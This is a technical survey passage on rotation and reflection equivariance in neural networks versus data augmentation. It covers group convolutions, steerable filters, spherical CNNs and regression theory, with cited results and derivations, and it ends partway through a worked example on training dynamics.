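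Nonlinear steps and subsampling carry over unchanged from ordinary convolutional networks. Subsampling leaves the network equivariant to fewer shifts, but it can preserve equivariance to all four rotations. A layer's bias must be the same in all four planes of a feature map. At the end, the network takes the largest of the four values at each position, which removes the rotation coordinate and leaves an ordinary feature map that rotates with the image. Pooling over positions then makes the output invariant. Adding reflections to the group gives p4m, whose feature maps have eight planes instead of four.

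### Weights and computation

A group convolution with the same number of filters as an ordinary layer would have four times as many weights, since each filter has four planes for every incoming feature map. Cohen and Welling therefore halved the number of filters. Their ordinary network for digits has 20 feature maps per layer, so a typical layer with 3 × 3 filters has 20 × 20 × 9 = 3,600 weights. With 10 group feature maps, the layer also has 10 × 10 × 4 × 9 = 3,600 weights.

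The group convolution layer performs four times as many multiplications as the ordinary layer. Its ten group feature maps have 40 planes, all connected to the 40 planes of the next layer, which takes 40 × 40 × 9 = 14,400 multiplications at each position. Rotating the filters adds almost no computation. How well group convolutions appear to do therefore depends heavily on whether a comparison fixes the number of weights or the amount of computation.

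### Rotated digits and early invariance

The rotated version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 images for training, 2,000 for choosing the design and 50,000 for testing. Cohen and Welling compared three networks with seven convolution layers and roughly equal numbers of weights. The ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. The network with group convolutions and a single pooling over rotations at the end misclassified 2.28%, compared with 3.98% for the best earlier method.

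The third network also used group convolutions but took the largest of the four values after every layer, so each layer passed on features without their orientation. Its error was 3.21%, which closed about two thirds of the gap between the other two networks, so much of the benefit came from just applying every filter in four orientations. The remaining third came from using information about how the parts were turned relative to each other, which the early pooling discarded.

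The size of this penalty depends on the design. With 16 orientations, *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (Weiler and Cesa, 2019) reports an error of 0.90% with pooling after every layer and 0.82% with pooling only at the end. Both networks had the same number of weights, so the one that pooled after every layer was much wider, which may have made up for some of the lost information. *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) argues that invariant classification does not need equivariant features. Its invariant networks were typically two to three times smaller than an equivariant baseline and had similar or better accuracy. The 2016 test shows that pooling over rotations after every small filter discards useful information, but better invariant features can avoid most of the loss.

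The rotated-digit results do not show how the group convolution compares with data augmentation, because Cohen and Welling did not train the ordinary network on further rotated copies of the digits. The training digits were already rotated at random, but each appeared in only one orientation.

### Upright photographs

Cohen and Welling varied data augmentation on CIFAR-10, using mirror images and small shifts. They replaced the convolutions in two existing networks, the nine-layer All-CNN and the 44-layer ResNet44, with group convolutions and kept the number of weights roughly constant. The entries are test errors.

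| Network | Built-in symmetry besides shifts | No augmentation | Mirror images and small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | None | 9.44% | 8.86% |
| All-CNN | Quarter turns | 8.84% | 7.67% |
| All-CNN | Quarter turns and mirror images | 7.59% | 7.04% |
| ResNet44 | None | 9.45% | 5.61% |
| ResNet44 | Quarter turns and mirror images | 6.46% | 4.94% |

For ResNet44, augmentation reduced the advantage of the built-in symmetry from 2.99 to 0.67 percentage points. For All-CNN, the advantage hardly changed, from 1.85 points without augmentation to 1.82 with it. Augmentation also had much less effect on the ordinary All-CNN than on the ordinary ResNet44. In a wider network with 26 layers, the built-in symmetry lowered the error from 5.27% to 4.19% even with augmentation. These results do not support a general rule about how much of the gap augmentation can close.

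The equivariant ResNet44 also gained from augmentation, although its layers are already equivariant to reflections and shifts. A likely reason is that subsampling and image borders break the exact shift symmetry.

Building in symmetry under quarter turns helps on CIFAR-10, although its photographs mostly show objects upright. Weiler and Cesa explain that edges and other small patterns occur in all orientations even when whole objects do not. A network can therefore benefit from sharing filters between orientations in its early layers, even if its output is not invariant to rotation.

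They tested this idea by dropping part of the symmetry at a chosen layer. On upright digits, a network invariant to 16 rotations and their mirror images had an error of 1.68%, because full invariance confuses some digits, including 6 and 9. Removing the symmetry constraint from the last layers reduced the error to 0.68%, compared with 0.82% for a similar network with no rotation symmetry.

### Filters for finer angles

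Rotating a square filter by a quarter turn only moves its weights to new places on the grid. Rotating it by 45 degrees would put weights between the pixels, and interpolating the values on the grid introduces errors. Steerable filters avoid these errors because they are weighted sums of fixed patterns, chosen so that the same patterns with different coefficients produce every rotated copy of the filter.

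The simplest example uses two patterns that vary around the centre of the filter as cos φ and sin φ, where φ is the direction from the centre. Turning the first pattern by an angle θ gives

cos(φ − θ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ.

For a turn of 45 degrees, the new filter is the sum of the two patterns, each multiplied by about 0.71. Convolution is linear, so the network can get the same result by mixing the outputs of the two patterns in the same proportions. Patterns such as cos 2φ and sin 2φ add finer detail. *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (Weiler, Hamprecht and Storath, 2017) combined such filters with group convolutions for many orientations.

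Weiler and Cesa then worked out which filters are possible for every group of rotations and mirror images of the plane. The features at a point may be numbers that a rotation leaves alone, arrows that it turns, or lists whose entries it moves around, like the four planes above. If k(d) is the table of weights at displacement d, the condition for equivariance is

k(gd) = ρ_out(g) k(d) ρ_in(g)⁻¹,

where ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) describe what the transformation g does to the incoming and outgoing features. The weights at one displacement thus determine those at all displacements that g can turn it into. The condition restricts how a filter varies around its centre but not how it varies with distance.

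Weiler and Cesa compared 57 versions of one network on rotated MNIST, each with about the same number of weights. Four orientations gave an error of 1.02%, eight gave 0.84% and twelve gave 0.80%, but adding more brought no gain. Networks designed for all angles, with scalars and vectors as features, did worse, with a best error of 1.01%. On a pixel grid, only quarter turns and mirror images can be exact symmetries. Patterns that change quickly around the centre cause aliasing, so Weiler and Cesa left them out where the pixels were too coarse.

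Filters that are unchanged by rotation need no rotated copies, but they cannot detect the direction of an edge. A network with only such filters had an error of 5.21% in the same comparison, worse than the ordinary network. *GMR-Conv* (2025) does much better on ImageNet by building its filters from smooth concentric rings and putting them into ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 73.1% on the original test images, compared with 74.2% for the ordinary network. On rotated images it was 69.7%, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary network and 42.4% for a version with steerable filters.

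### Comparison with rotation augmentation

Weiler and Cesa trained all their networks, including the ordinary one, on randomly rotated copies of the digits. The ordinary network still had an error of 2.87%, nearly three times that of the network with four orientations. On CIFAR-10 they used AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture of changes to the images. The ordinary network had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.05% for an equivariant network with about the same number of weights. A narrower equivariant network, which needed no more computation than the ordinary one, had an error of 2.39%.

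The result changes when the ordinary network is allowed more weights. Khetan, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Equivariance in Convolutional Networks*, gave ordinary and steerable networks the same number of feature maps and thus about the same cost per prediction. On rotated MNIST, the steerable network had an accuracy of 98.8% and the ordinary network with rotation augmentation had 98.4%. On rotated photographs from TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the augmented network was ahead in three of four comparisons:

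| Design | Orientations in the steerable network | Ordinary network with augmentation | Steerable network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4 | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| ResNet18 | 8 | 58.5% | 56.5% |
| VGG | 4 | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| VGG | 8 | 51.5% | 50.2% |

Khetan and colleagues suggest that the fixed patterns in steerable filters restrict the network too much. They also trained ordinary networks with an added penalty for equivariance error. This gave slightly better results than augmentation alone in all four comparisons, reaching 59.7% for ResNet18 with eight orientations.

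More recent tests have mostly favoured built-in symmetry. On all five datasets in *GC-LIF*, group-convolution networks trained without rotated images had higher average accuracy over all orientations than ordinary networks trained with them, though the difference was statistically clear on only three. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares two versions of a network that processes image patches as sequences, using 100 classes of ImageNet. Training the ordinary version on rotations of up to 180 degrees lowered its accuracy on upright images from 88.0% to 86.5%, and its accuracy still varied between 85.0% and 86.5% across four orientations. The equivariant version stayed between 88.4% and 88.6% for every amount of augmentation.

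The largest differences come from small training sets. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built quarter-turn symmetry into a version of ConvNeXt. They kept the total number of planes fixed, so the network had one sixth as many weights as the ordinary version and used 37% fewer FLOPs. They trained it from scratch on nine collections of between 3,300 and 262,000 images, most of them upright in both training and testing. Its average accuracy was 10.3 points higher than the ordinary network's. Training the ordinary network on quarter-turned copies lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points, probably because it had to use capacity on orientations that the test did not contain.

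The equivariant network with an invariant last step is a fairer comparison for the ordinary network with augmentation, since both must treat all orientations alike. It was 13 points more accurate than the ordinary network, but 5 points less accurate than the version that passed the four orientations to the classifier separately. That version is not invariant, and a quarter turn changed 31% of its predictions. That version's advantage on upright pictures therefore came from the shared filters and the orientation information they preserve, rather than from robustness to rotation.

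The advantage shrank by about 10 points for every tenfold increase in training images, which would bring it to zero at about 267,000 images. This estimate comes from only nine collections that differ in many other ways. The amount of rotation symmetry in the pictures did not predict the gain. Aircraft photographs, which have a clear upright position, gained the most, and microscope images of tissue, which have none, gained little. But the tissue collection was also the largest, so its small gain fits the trend with size. When Hölzl and colleagues pretrained both networks on ImageNet, the ordinary one did better by 2.8 points on average.

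### Mirror symmetry and ImageNet

ImageNet has more than a million training images, so there is less to gain from using symmetry to save data, and the extra computation of group convolutions is harder to justify. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) cite earlier work in which rotation-invariant ResNets usually beat ordinary ones with the same number of weights on ImageNet, but took far longer to train. They therefore sought to use symmetry to reduce computation, starting with left-right mirroring, which they call flopping.

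A group convolution for mirroring stores two values, a from a filter and b from its mirrored copy. Mirroring the image swaps them. Bökman and colleagues store the sum a + b and the difference a − b instead. Mirroring leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference. If x₊ contains all the unchanged features and x₋ all the sign-changing ones, a general linear layer computes

y₊ = A x₊ + B x₋,
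y₋ = C x₊ + D x₋.

B must be zero for y₊ to stay the same when x₋ changes sign, and C must be zero for y₋ to change sign with x₋. Only A and D remain, so the layer needs half as many weights and multiplications. With four features in and four out, for example, multiplications fall from 16 to 8.

Nonlinear steps would mix the two kinds of feature, so the network converts the sums and differences to a and b, applies the nonlinear step to each, and converts the results back to sums and differences. Attention needs only a small change, because the product of two sign-changing features stays the same under mirroring. The final classifier uses only features that mirroring leaves unchanged.

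Bökman and colleagues also argue that this restriction does little harm, because ordinary networks learn approximate mirror symmetry anyway. If mirroring an image changes a layer's features by a fixed linear rule, applying the rule twice must restore them, and the features can then always be rewritten so that each one either stays the same or changes sign. This does not determine how many of each kind a network needs. Their networks use equal numbers, while earlier work found that ordinary classifiers often learn more unchanged features.

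*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all eight quarter turns and mirror images. Its equivariant linear layers have one eighth as many weights as ordinary ones and use 5.33 times fewer FLOPs. The table compares both methods in ViT-H, a vision transformer with 632 million weights. Speed is measured in images per second, relative to the ordinary network in the same paper.

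| Built-in symmetry in ViT-H | ImageNet accuracy | FLOPs | Speed | Change in accuracy on randomly rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 100% | 1.00 | −12.6 points |
| Mirroring, all layers | 84.4% | 52% | 1.16 | not reported |
| Mirroring, first half | 85.0% | 76% | 1.08 | −13.4 points |
| Quarter turns and mirroring, first half, then unconstrained | 85.0% | 61% | 1.16 | −13.4 points |
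| Quarter turns and mirroring, first half, then invariant | 84.7% | 62% | 1.15 | 0.0 points |

The symmetry saved much more arithmetic than time, because graphics processors handle many small multiplications less efficiently than a few large ones. Nordström and colleagues expect the gap to close in larger networks. A mirror-symmetric version of the small ConvNeXt was slower than the original and less accurate, at 76.8% compared with 79.7%. The large ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 82.6% with and without the symmetry, but the symmetric version used half the FLOPs. Bökman and colleagues used settings chosen for the ordinary versions and trained each network only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

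Part of the saving comes from splitting the layers into blocks, which a designer could do without any symmetry. Nordström and colleagues tested this in the smaller ViT-B by keeping the blocks but letting the first layer produce arbitrary features. This version reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the version whose first half was equivariant, so the symmetry improved accuracy slightly.

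## Images on a sphere: class labels compared with pixel maps

A panoramic camera records the view in every direction, so its images lie on a sphere around it. Global maps of temperature or wind also cover a sphere. The natural symmetry group for such images is SO(3), which consists of all rotations of three-dimensional space. In *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images*, Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues (2022) tested whether augmentation can replace an equivariant architecture. Some networks classified whole images, and others segmented them by labelling every pixel. Augmentation could replace the equivariant architecture for classification but not for segmentation.

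### From a flat map to a spherical convolution

Ordinary convolutional networks need a rectangular grid, so the usual approach is to unroll the sphere into a map with longitude running across and latitude running up. All circles of latitude have the same width on this map, although the real circles shrink towards the poles. A shape at 60 degrees latitude therefore looks twice as wide as the same shape on the equator, and a shape that covers a pole spreads across the full width of the map. Turning the sphere about its polar axis only produces a circular shift of the map, but tilting the axis stretches some parts and squeezes others, which no shift can reproduce. A filter that matches a shape at the equator therefore fails to match it near a pole.

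A better grid would not fully solve the problem, because a sphere has no perfectly symmetric grid. Cohen, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *Spherical CNNs*, instead changed the convolution. Their filter rotates over the sphere rather than sliding across a map. For each rotation R, the layer multiplies the rotated filter by the image and adds up the products over all points p:

(w ⋆ x)(R) = ∫ w(R⁻¹p) x(p) dp.

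The integral replaces the sum over pixels. Rotating the image by Q first gives

(w ⋆ Qx)(R) = ∫ w(R⁻¹p) x(Q⁻¹p) dp
= ∫ w(R⁻¹Qp) x(p) dp
= (w ⋆ x)(Q⁻¹R).

The second line renames the points, which is valid because rotations preserve areas on the sphere. Rotating the image gives the same output values, assigned to different rotations, so the layer is equivariant.

The output has one value for each rotation rather than for each point of the sphere. Two numbers determine where the rotation puts the filter's centre, and a third determines which way the filter faces. The third number plays the same role as the four planes of the group convolution for quarter turns. Without it, every filter would have to be circularly symmetric. Later layers use the same formula, but their filters and feature maps are both functions of the rotation.

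Computing these integrals directly would be slow, so the network represents images and filters as sums of spherical harmonics, which are smooth waves on the sphere. A rotation only mixes waves of the same frequency, so the layer can multiply coefficients one frequency at a time. Nonlinear steps still work on a grid and introduce some equivariance error, but in tests by Cohen and colleagues this error did not build up from layer to layer.

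The last step depends on the task. For classification, the network averages each feature over all rotations, which gives a number that stays the same when the image rotates. For segmentation, Gerken and colleagues added a layer that combines the values for all orientations of the filter at each point of the sphere. This produces a map that rotates with the image.

### Digits and clothing on a sphere

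In an early test, Cohen and colleagues projected handwritten digits onto a sphere, then trained and tested small networks on randomly rotated copies. The spherical network was 95% accurate and an ordinary network on the flat map was 23% accurate, which suggested that augmentation fails even for classification.

Gerken and colleagues used larger networks and more augmentation. They trained the equivariant networks only on unrotated digits and the ordinary networks on randomly rotated ones. The original collection has 60,000 training digits, so larger training sets repeated digits in new orientations. To avoid favouring either type of network, they generated 20 random designs for each range of sizes and kept the one that did best on a reference task.

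On smaller training sets, an equivariant classifier with 150,000 weights did better than ordinary classifiers with up to 2.5 million. But the ordinary networks kept improving as the number of rotated copies grew. One with 5 million weights eventually reached 97.49% accuracy, compared with 97.64% for the equivariant network.

For segmentation, the networks labelled each pixel as background or as part of a particular digit. The score was the intersection over union, averaged over all classes except the background. For each class, this is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the correct region, divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, two regions of 100 pixels that share 80 score 80/120, or 67%.

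An equivariant network with 204,000 weights scored 78.28% after training on 60,000 unrotated images. A larger one with 820,000 weights scored 76.71%, so the smaller network was already large enough. The ordinary networks, with 218,000, 1 million and 5.5 million weights, all levelled off well below the equivariant networks, and the largest did no better than the one with 1 million. Increasing the training set from 240,000 to 1.2 million images brought almost no improvement.

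The equivariant network kept its lead when each sphere showed four digits, and when items of clothing replaced the digits. All scores were lower for clothing, partly because accurate clothing masks were hard to construct.

The equivariant segmentation network took 111 milliseconds to process one image, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary network of similar size. With each network running at its best batch size, the equivariant one processed 14.6 images per second and the ordinary one 682. The final layer alone took 40% of the equivariant network's time. Training was also about ten times slower per image, but the equivariant classifier needed no rotated copies of the training images. It reached its 97.64% accuracy in 15 hours, while the ordinary classifier with 5 million weights took 26 hours to reach 97.49%.

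### Explaining the gap

A classifier should give the same label to every rotation of an image, so it can discard the orientation. Small errors in its features do no harm as long as the correct class still has the highest score. A segmenter must produce a map that rotates with the image, so it has to retain positions, and every misplaced pixel lowers its accuracy. Augmentation provides only a sample of these rotated maps, and the network must generalise from them to the rest.

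Measurements inside networks for flat photographs fit this account. Lin and colleagues found that augmentation raised both equivariance and invariance in the deep layers of a classifier. In a segmentation network, it mainly affected the early layers of the decoder, which restores full resolution. The equivariance score there rose from about 0.44 to 0.63, while invariance stayed low. A segmentation network therefore has to learn something different from what a classifier learns under augmentation, although these results don't show that it is harder to learn.

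To check whether the ordinary networks were too small, Gerken and colleagues trained them on unrotated digits near the centre of the map, where distortion is lowest. When the test digits were also unrotated, the larger ordinary networks did slightly better than the equivariant one, so they had enough weights to segment digits in one orientation. Handling all orientations could take more weights, but going from 1 million to 5.5 million did not help.

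Distortion in the flat map is a more plausible alternative explanation for the gap on rotated digits. When Gerken and colleagues moved the unrotated digits from the centre of the map to a pole, the ordinary networks did considerably worse, even though the training and test digits were in the same place. The equivariant network was unaffected. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from using a flat map, and an unconstrained network designed for the sphere might avoid that part.

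The architecture of the ordinary segmentation networks also limits what they can learn, because each output pixel depends only on a window of the input. The filter sizes and subsampling steps that Gerken and colleagues list imply windows between 45 and 59 pixels wide, on a map 100 pixels wide. The convolutions do not wrap around from one side of the map to the other. If a rotation moves a digit onto a pole or across the edge of the map, no output pixel can depend on the whole digit, however many rotated copies the network trains on. The ordinary classifiers do not have this limitation because their last layers combine information from the entire map.

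Gerken and colleagues made the correct masks by marking every pixel brighter than a threshold as part of the digit, which is another reason for doubt. In images with one digit, a program could come close to the correct mask by giving every bright pixel the label chosen by a classifier. An ordinary classifier trained with augmentation names the digit correctly more than 97% of the time, so the need for an equivariant output can't by itself explain why the ordinary segmentation networks did so much worse. The experiment shows that augmentation was not enough for these particular networks, but it doesn't show that augmentation fails for equivariant tasks in general.

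### Weather maps and other later tests

*SO(3)-Equivariant Neural Networks for Learning from Scalar and Vector Fields on Spheres* (Ballerin, Blaser and Grong, 2025) repeated the digit classification with networks of about 2 million weights. After training on all rotations, the ordinary network reached 98.75% accuracy, compared with 97.23% for a spherical network and 97.81% for a new design with fewer restrictions on its filters. When the input was a vector field derived from each digit, the two equivariant networks were more accurate than the ordinary one by about half a percentage point.

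They also tested three tasks with equivariant outputs, using global weather data. The table gives each network's typical error in predicted wind after training on rotated data.

| Task | Ordinary network | Spherical network | New equivariant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the wind 24 hours ahead | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| Estimate the wind from temperature | 1.48 | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Compress and restore a wind map | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2.01 |

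The ordinary network did best on all three weather tests, the opposite of the segmentation result. But these tests only used rotations about a single axis. For digits, an ordinary network trained on rotations about one axis was only 48% accurate on arbitrary rotations, so success on the weather tests may not extend to all rotations. The ordinary network was also ahead when neither the training nor the test data included rotations, so its lead may come from a better fit to weather data rather than from learning the symmetry. In the compression task, it also had more than twice as many weights.

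Ballerin and colleagues found a much larger difference in training time than Gerken and colleagues did. Their spherical network was about 193 times slower than the ordinary one. It needed fewer epochs, but its total training time was still about 45 times as long.

On other data too, the type of output doesn't reliably predict whether augmentation will be enough. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) describes a task with invariant labels on which an equivariant model reached the target score with 400 training examples, while a model trained with augmentation never reached it. Group averaging at prediction time closed the gap, so the augmented model had learned something useful but had not become invariant.

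*Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) covers networks that estimate the effects of eddies too small to appear in a coarse fluid simulation. The benefit of built-in symmetry depended on how much of the surrounding flow the network could use. Among networks that used the surrounding flow, an equivariant one had a lower error at every training set size than an ordinary one with augmentation. When networks used only the values at a single point, however, the one with built-in symmetry did worse than the ordinary ones.

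The differences are also smaller in segmentation of flat images. Ghyselinck, Delchevalerie and colleagues (2024), in *On the effectiveness of Rotation-Equivariance in U-Net*, trained ordinary and equivariant networks with quarter turns and mirror images as augmentation. With 11 million weights, the best equivariant network scored 79.0% for outlining polyps in colon images, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. This difference is similar to the variation between repeated runs. The ordinary network did better at outlining cell nuclei. The equivariant networks also had larger filters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of symmetry.

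### Real panoramas

Panoramas of rooms and streets contain far more detail than projected digits, which are small, simple images equally likely to appear in any orientation. The camera is also usually upright in panoramas. In *HEAL-SWIN*, Carlsson, Gerken and colleagues (2023) tested an unconstrained transformer on a spherical grid with pixels of equal area. On 1,413 indoor panoramas, a version with 1.5 million weights scored 44.3%, compared with 39.4% to 41.9% for three equivariant networks. A suitable grid can therefore matter more than built-in rotation symmetry when the images are upright. The test did not include unfamiliar rotations, and Carlsson and colleagues still expected equivariance to improve their model considerably.

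The choice of grid also affects how researchers score the results. Carlsson and colleagues compared this transformer with a similar flat one on simulated street scenes. This transformer scored higher when they measured overlap on the sphere (94.7% against 91.8%), but lower when they measured it on the flat picture (89.9% against 93.0%).

In *SO3UFormer*, Zhu, Jiang and Fan (2026) trained all the networks on indoor panoramas rotated by at most 35 degrees, then tested them on much larger rotations as well.

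| Network | Built-in rotation symmetry | Score, rotations up to 35 degrees | Score, arbitrary rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereUFormer | None | 67.5% | 25.3% |
| IcoCNN | Equivariant by design | 59.9% | 59.2% |
| SO3UFormer | Approximate | 72.0% | 70.7% |

SphereUFormer, a spherical transformer, takes each point's latitude as input. Removing this input raised its score on arbitrary rotations from 25.3% to 64.7%, so most of its failure on them came from relying on latitude. SO3UFormer also bases its attention on distances and areas on the sphere. Its equivariance is only approximate because the sphere must be divided into a finite grid.

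These results confirm that built-in symmetry protects against unfamiliar rotations in realistic scenes. They don't show whether augmentation could do the same, because the ordinary networks had trained on only a limited range of rotations. Augmentation with all rotations is practical for panoramas, and *PanoVGGT* (2026), which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, uses it. The system rotates each picture together with its depth map and changes the recorded camera position and orientation to match.

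Protection against rotation also slightly lowers the score when the camera stays upright. When Zhu and colleagues trained and tested only on upright panoramas, SphereUFormer scored 69.8% and SO3UFormer 68.0%. Latitude is useful in such pictures because floors are at the bottom and ceilings at the top.

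## Linear regression and very wide networks, where the gain can be proved

The networks compared so far often differed in width, grid or training time as well as in symmetry. Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of symmetry alone. A linear model predicts a number as a weighted sum w·x of d features. In each of the n training examples, the target is the true weighted sum plus random noise with variance s². Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on these examples.

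Suppose the features are readings from ten rings of five sensors, so d = 50, and the true answer doesn't change when the readings in every ring shift around it by the same number of places. A weighted sum has this symmetry only if the five weights within each ring are equal. The true rule therefore depends only on the ring totals, so the number of invariant features is d₀ = 10.

### The symmetric part and the remainder

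Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, split any predictor f into its group average f̄ and a remainder h = f − f̄. For example, if swapping two readings is a symmetry, 3x₁ + x₂ splits into the average 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the remainder x₁ − x₂. The swap reverses the sign of the remainder, so it averages to zero over the group, as every remainder does.

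Let q be any invariant function, and write E for the average over all inputs. If x and gx are equally likely inputs, then

E[q(x) h(x)] = E[q(gx) h(gx)] = E[q(x) h(gx)].

This holds for every g, so it also holds if we average the last expression over the group. The average of h(gx) is zero, and therefore E[q(x) h(x)] = 0. The true function f* and the group average f̄ are both invariant, so we can take q = f̄ − f*. The cross term then disappears when we expand the squared error:

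E[(f − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[h²].

Zhou and colleagues recall this theorem about group averaging, which means that the remainder can only add error. If the true rule is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the two readings are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the predictor 3x₁ + x₂ has an error of 2, all from the remainder. The proof does not require f to be linear, so it also covers neural networks, and Elesedy and Zaidi extend it to equivariant functions. The first equality fails if the inputs have a usual orientation, and augmentation can then raise the error.

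### Three fits to the same data

The size of the remainder depends on the noise and the number of examples. Elesedy and Zaidi calculate it for independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1. If n is greater than d + 1, noise gives each fitted weight an expected squared error of s²/(n − d − 1). The sum of these errors over the weights is the excess error, the part of the prediction error not caused by noise in the test targets.

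An unconstrained fit has d such weights, so its expected excess error is

s²d/(n − d − 1).

Averaging this fit over the group afterwards removes the errors in the d − d₀ directions that the symmetry rules out, which leaves

s²d₀/(n − d − 1).

Imposing the symmetry before the fit means that least squares has only d₀ weights to determine. The same formula with d₀ in place of d gives

s²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1).

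The table shows the three errors for the rings of sensors, with s² = 1.

| Training examples | Unconstrained | Averaged after the fit | Constrained before the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.56 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

With 100 examples, averaging removes four fifths of the excess error, and the constraint removes almost half of what is left. The constraint does better because it uses all the data to estimate ten weights instead of fifty. With 1,000 examples the two methods are nearly equal, but the unconstrained fit still has about five times their excess error. The unconstrained fit needs 496 examples to match the constrained fit with 100.

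The difference is largest when there are about as many examples as features. With 50 examples, the expected error of the unconstrained fit is infinite, while the constrained fit has an excess error of 0.26. With fewer than 49 examples, many choices of weights fit the training data exactly, and the calculation is for the least-squares fit with the smallest weights. Averaging then helps even without noise, because the examples don't determine the weights in every direction. With 25 examples and s² = 1, averaging lowers the error by 0.83 plus 0.20 times the sum of the squared true weights.

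The formulas for equivariant outputs have the same form. For a linear layer on the ring of six readings, shift equivariance removes 30 of the 36 free weights. Averaging the fitted layer over the shifts therefore lowers its expected error by 30s²/(n − 7). With 107 examples and s² = 1, the excess error falls from 0.36 to 0.06. In linear regression, the gain depends on how many free weights the symmetry removes, and an equivariant task is not inherently harder to learn by augmentation than an invariant one.

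### Full augmentation gives the constrained fit

Suppose we train the ordinary linear model on every transformed copy of every example. We can split its weights into a symmetric part w̄ and a remainder v, just as we split the predictor. The symmetric part gives the same prediction for all copies of an example, so the squared error on one copy is

(y − w̄·x − v·gx)².

The average of v·gx over the group is zero, so the cross term disappears again when we average over all copies:

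(y − w̄·x)² + average of (v·gx)².

The first term is the error of the constrained model. The second is never negative and is zero when v = 0. Least squares on the fully augmented data therefore gives the same weights as the constrained model, or the same smallest solution if several fit equally well. This holds for every training set, whether or not the input distribution is symmetric.

In the example with 100 training examples, an ordinary model trained on all five shifted copies thus also has an excess error of 0.11. The theorem supports using a known symmetry, but gives no reason to prefer an equivariant architecture to augmentation. Fitting without augmentation and averaging afterwards is worse, with an excess error of 0.20.

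Training on every copy isn't necessary, since about r/r_inv random transformations are enough. Tahmasebi and colleagues derive this number from the error of projection estimators, a simpler relative of least squares, which is of the order of

r_inv/n + r/(n|S|),

where r and r_inv correspond to d and d₀ and |S| is the number of sampled transformations. For the rings of sensors, r/r_inv is 5, even if every reordering within a ring is a symmetry. That group has about 6 × 10²⁰ members, but its invariant features are the same ten totals. Reusing one random sample of transformations for all tasks of this kind requires a somewhat larger sample, by a factor that grows only logarithmically.

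### From linear to kernel regression

Kernel regression can represent much more complicated functions than linear regression. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Averaging k(x, gx′) over all transformations g in the group makes the similarities, and therefore the predictions, invariant. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (Elesedy, 2021) proves that averaging a fitted kernel model's predictions over the group lowers its expected error whenever the targets are noisy, the true function is invariant and the group leaves the input distribution unchanged. The only exception is a kernel whose functions are all invariant already.

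Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculate how quickly the error falls with more data if the kernel has the symmetry built in. Treat each orbit as a single point, and let D be the dimension of the resulting space and V its volume. If the true function has a well-behaved derivatives (in the sense that their squares have finite averages), the excess error is proportional to

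(s²V/n)^(a/(a + D/2)).

They also prove that no other method can achieve a better rate for all functions of this smoothness.

For a finite group, V is the original volume divided by the number of transformations |G|, so n examples reduce the error as much as n|G| examples would without the symmetry. A continuous group can also lower the dimension D, which makes the error fall faster as data are added. On the surface of a sphere, for example, a function that is invariant to rotations about the polar axis depends only on latitude, so D falls from 2 to 1. If a = 2, the exponent rises from 0.67 to 0.8. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 18 times as many examples instead of 32.

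Here, as in linear regression, the gain reflects the fraction of the model's independent functions that are invariant. Among linear functions of the 50 readings, this fraction is 10/50 for both the group of five shifts and the group of 6 × 10²⁰ reorderings, which is why they brought the same gain. As a model includes increasingly detailed functions, the fraction approaches 1/|G|. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the gain of a kernel method accordingly approaches |G| only as the training set grows, so with a hundred examples, a group of 10²⁰ symmetries does not multiply the effective number of examples by 10²⁰.

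These theorems compare models that use a symmetry with models that ignore it, so they do not show that data augmentation is inferior. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) cites earlier proofs that training a kernel model on augmented data is equivalent to using a suitably augmented kernel.

### Training that starts from an equivariant network

The output of a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, so the argument for linear models does not carry over. In *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023) used a different relation between inputs and weights. If the nonlinear steps are equivariant, then

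f_w(gx) = g f_(g⁻¹w)(x),

where f_w is the network with weights w. Transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the weights the other way and then transforming the output. For quarter turns of an image, for instance, transforming the weights of a convolution layer can mean turning its filters.

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. On fully augmented data, it equals the average of the ordinary loss over all transformed versions of the weights:

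L_aug(w) = (1/|G|) Σ L(gw).

Transforming w only reorders the terms, so L_aug(gw) = L_aug(w). If every layer is equivariant, meaning that gw = w for every g, then g also leaves the gradient of the loss at w unchanged. A training step along this gradient gives weights that still satisfy gw = w, so the network stays equivariant even though its architecture doesn't force it to.

It may stay equivariant only in the way that a ball can stay on top of a ridge. Consider a made-up loss with two weights, where the symmetry reverses the sign of v:

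L(u, v) = (u − 1)² + (v² − ½)².

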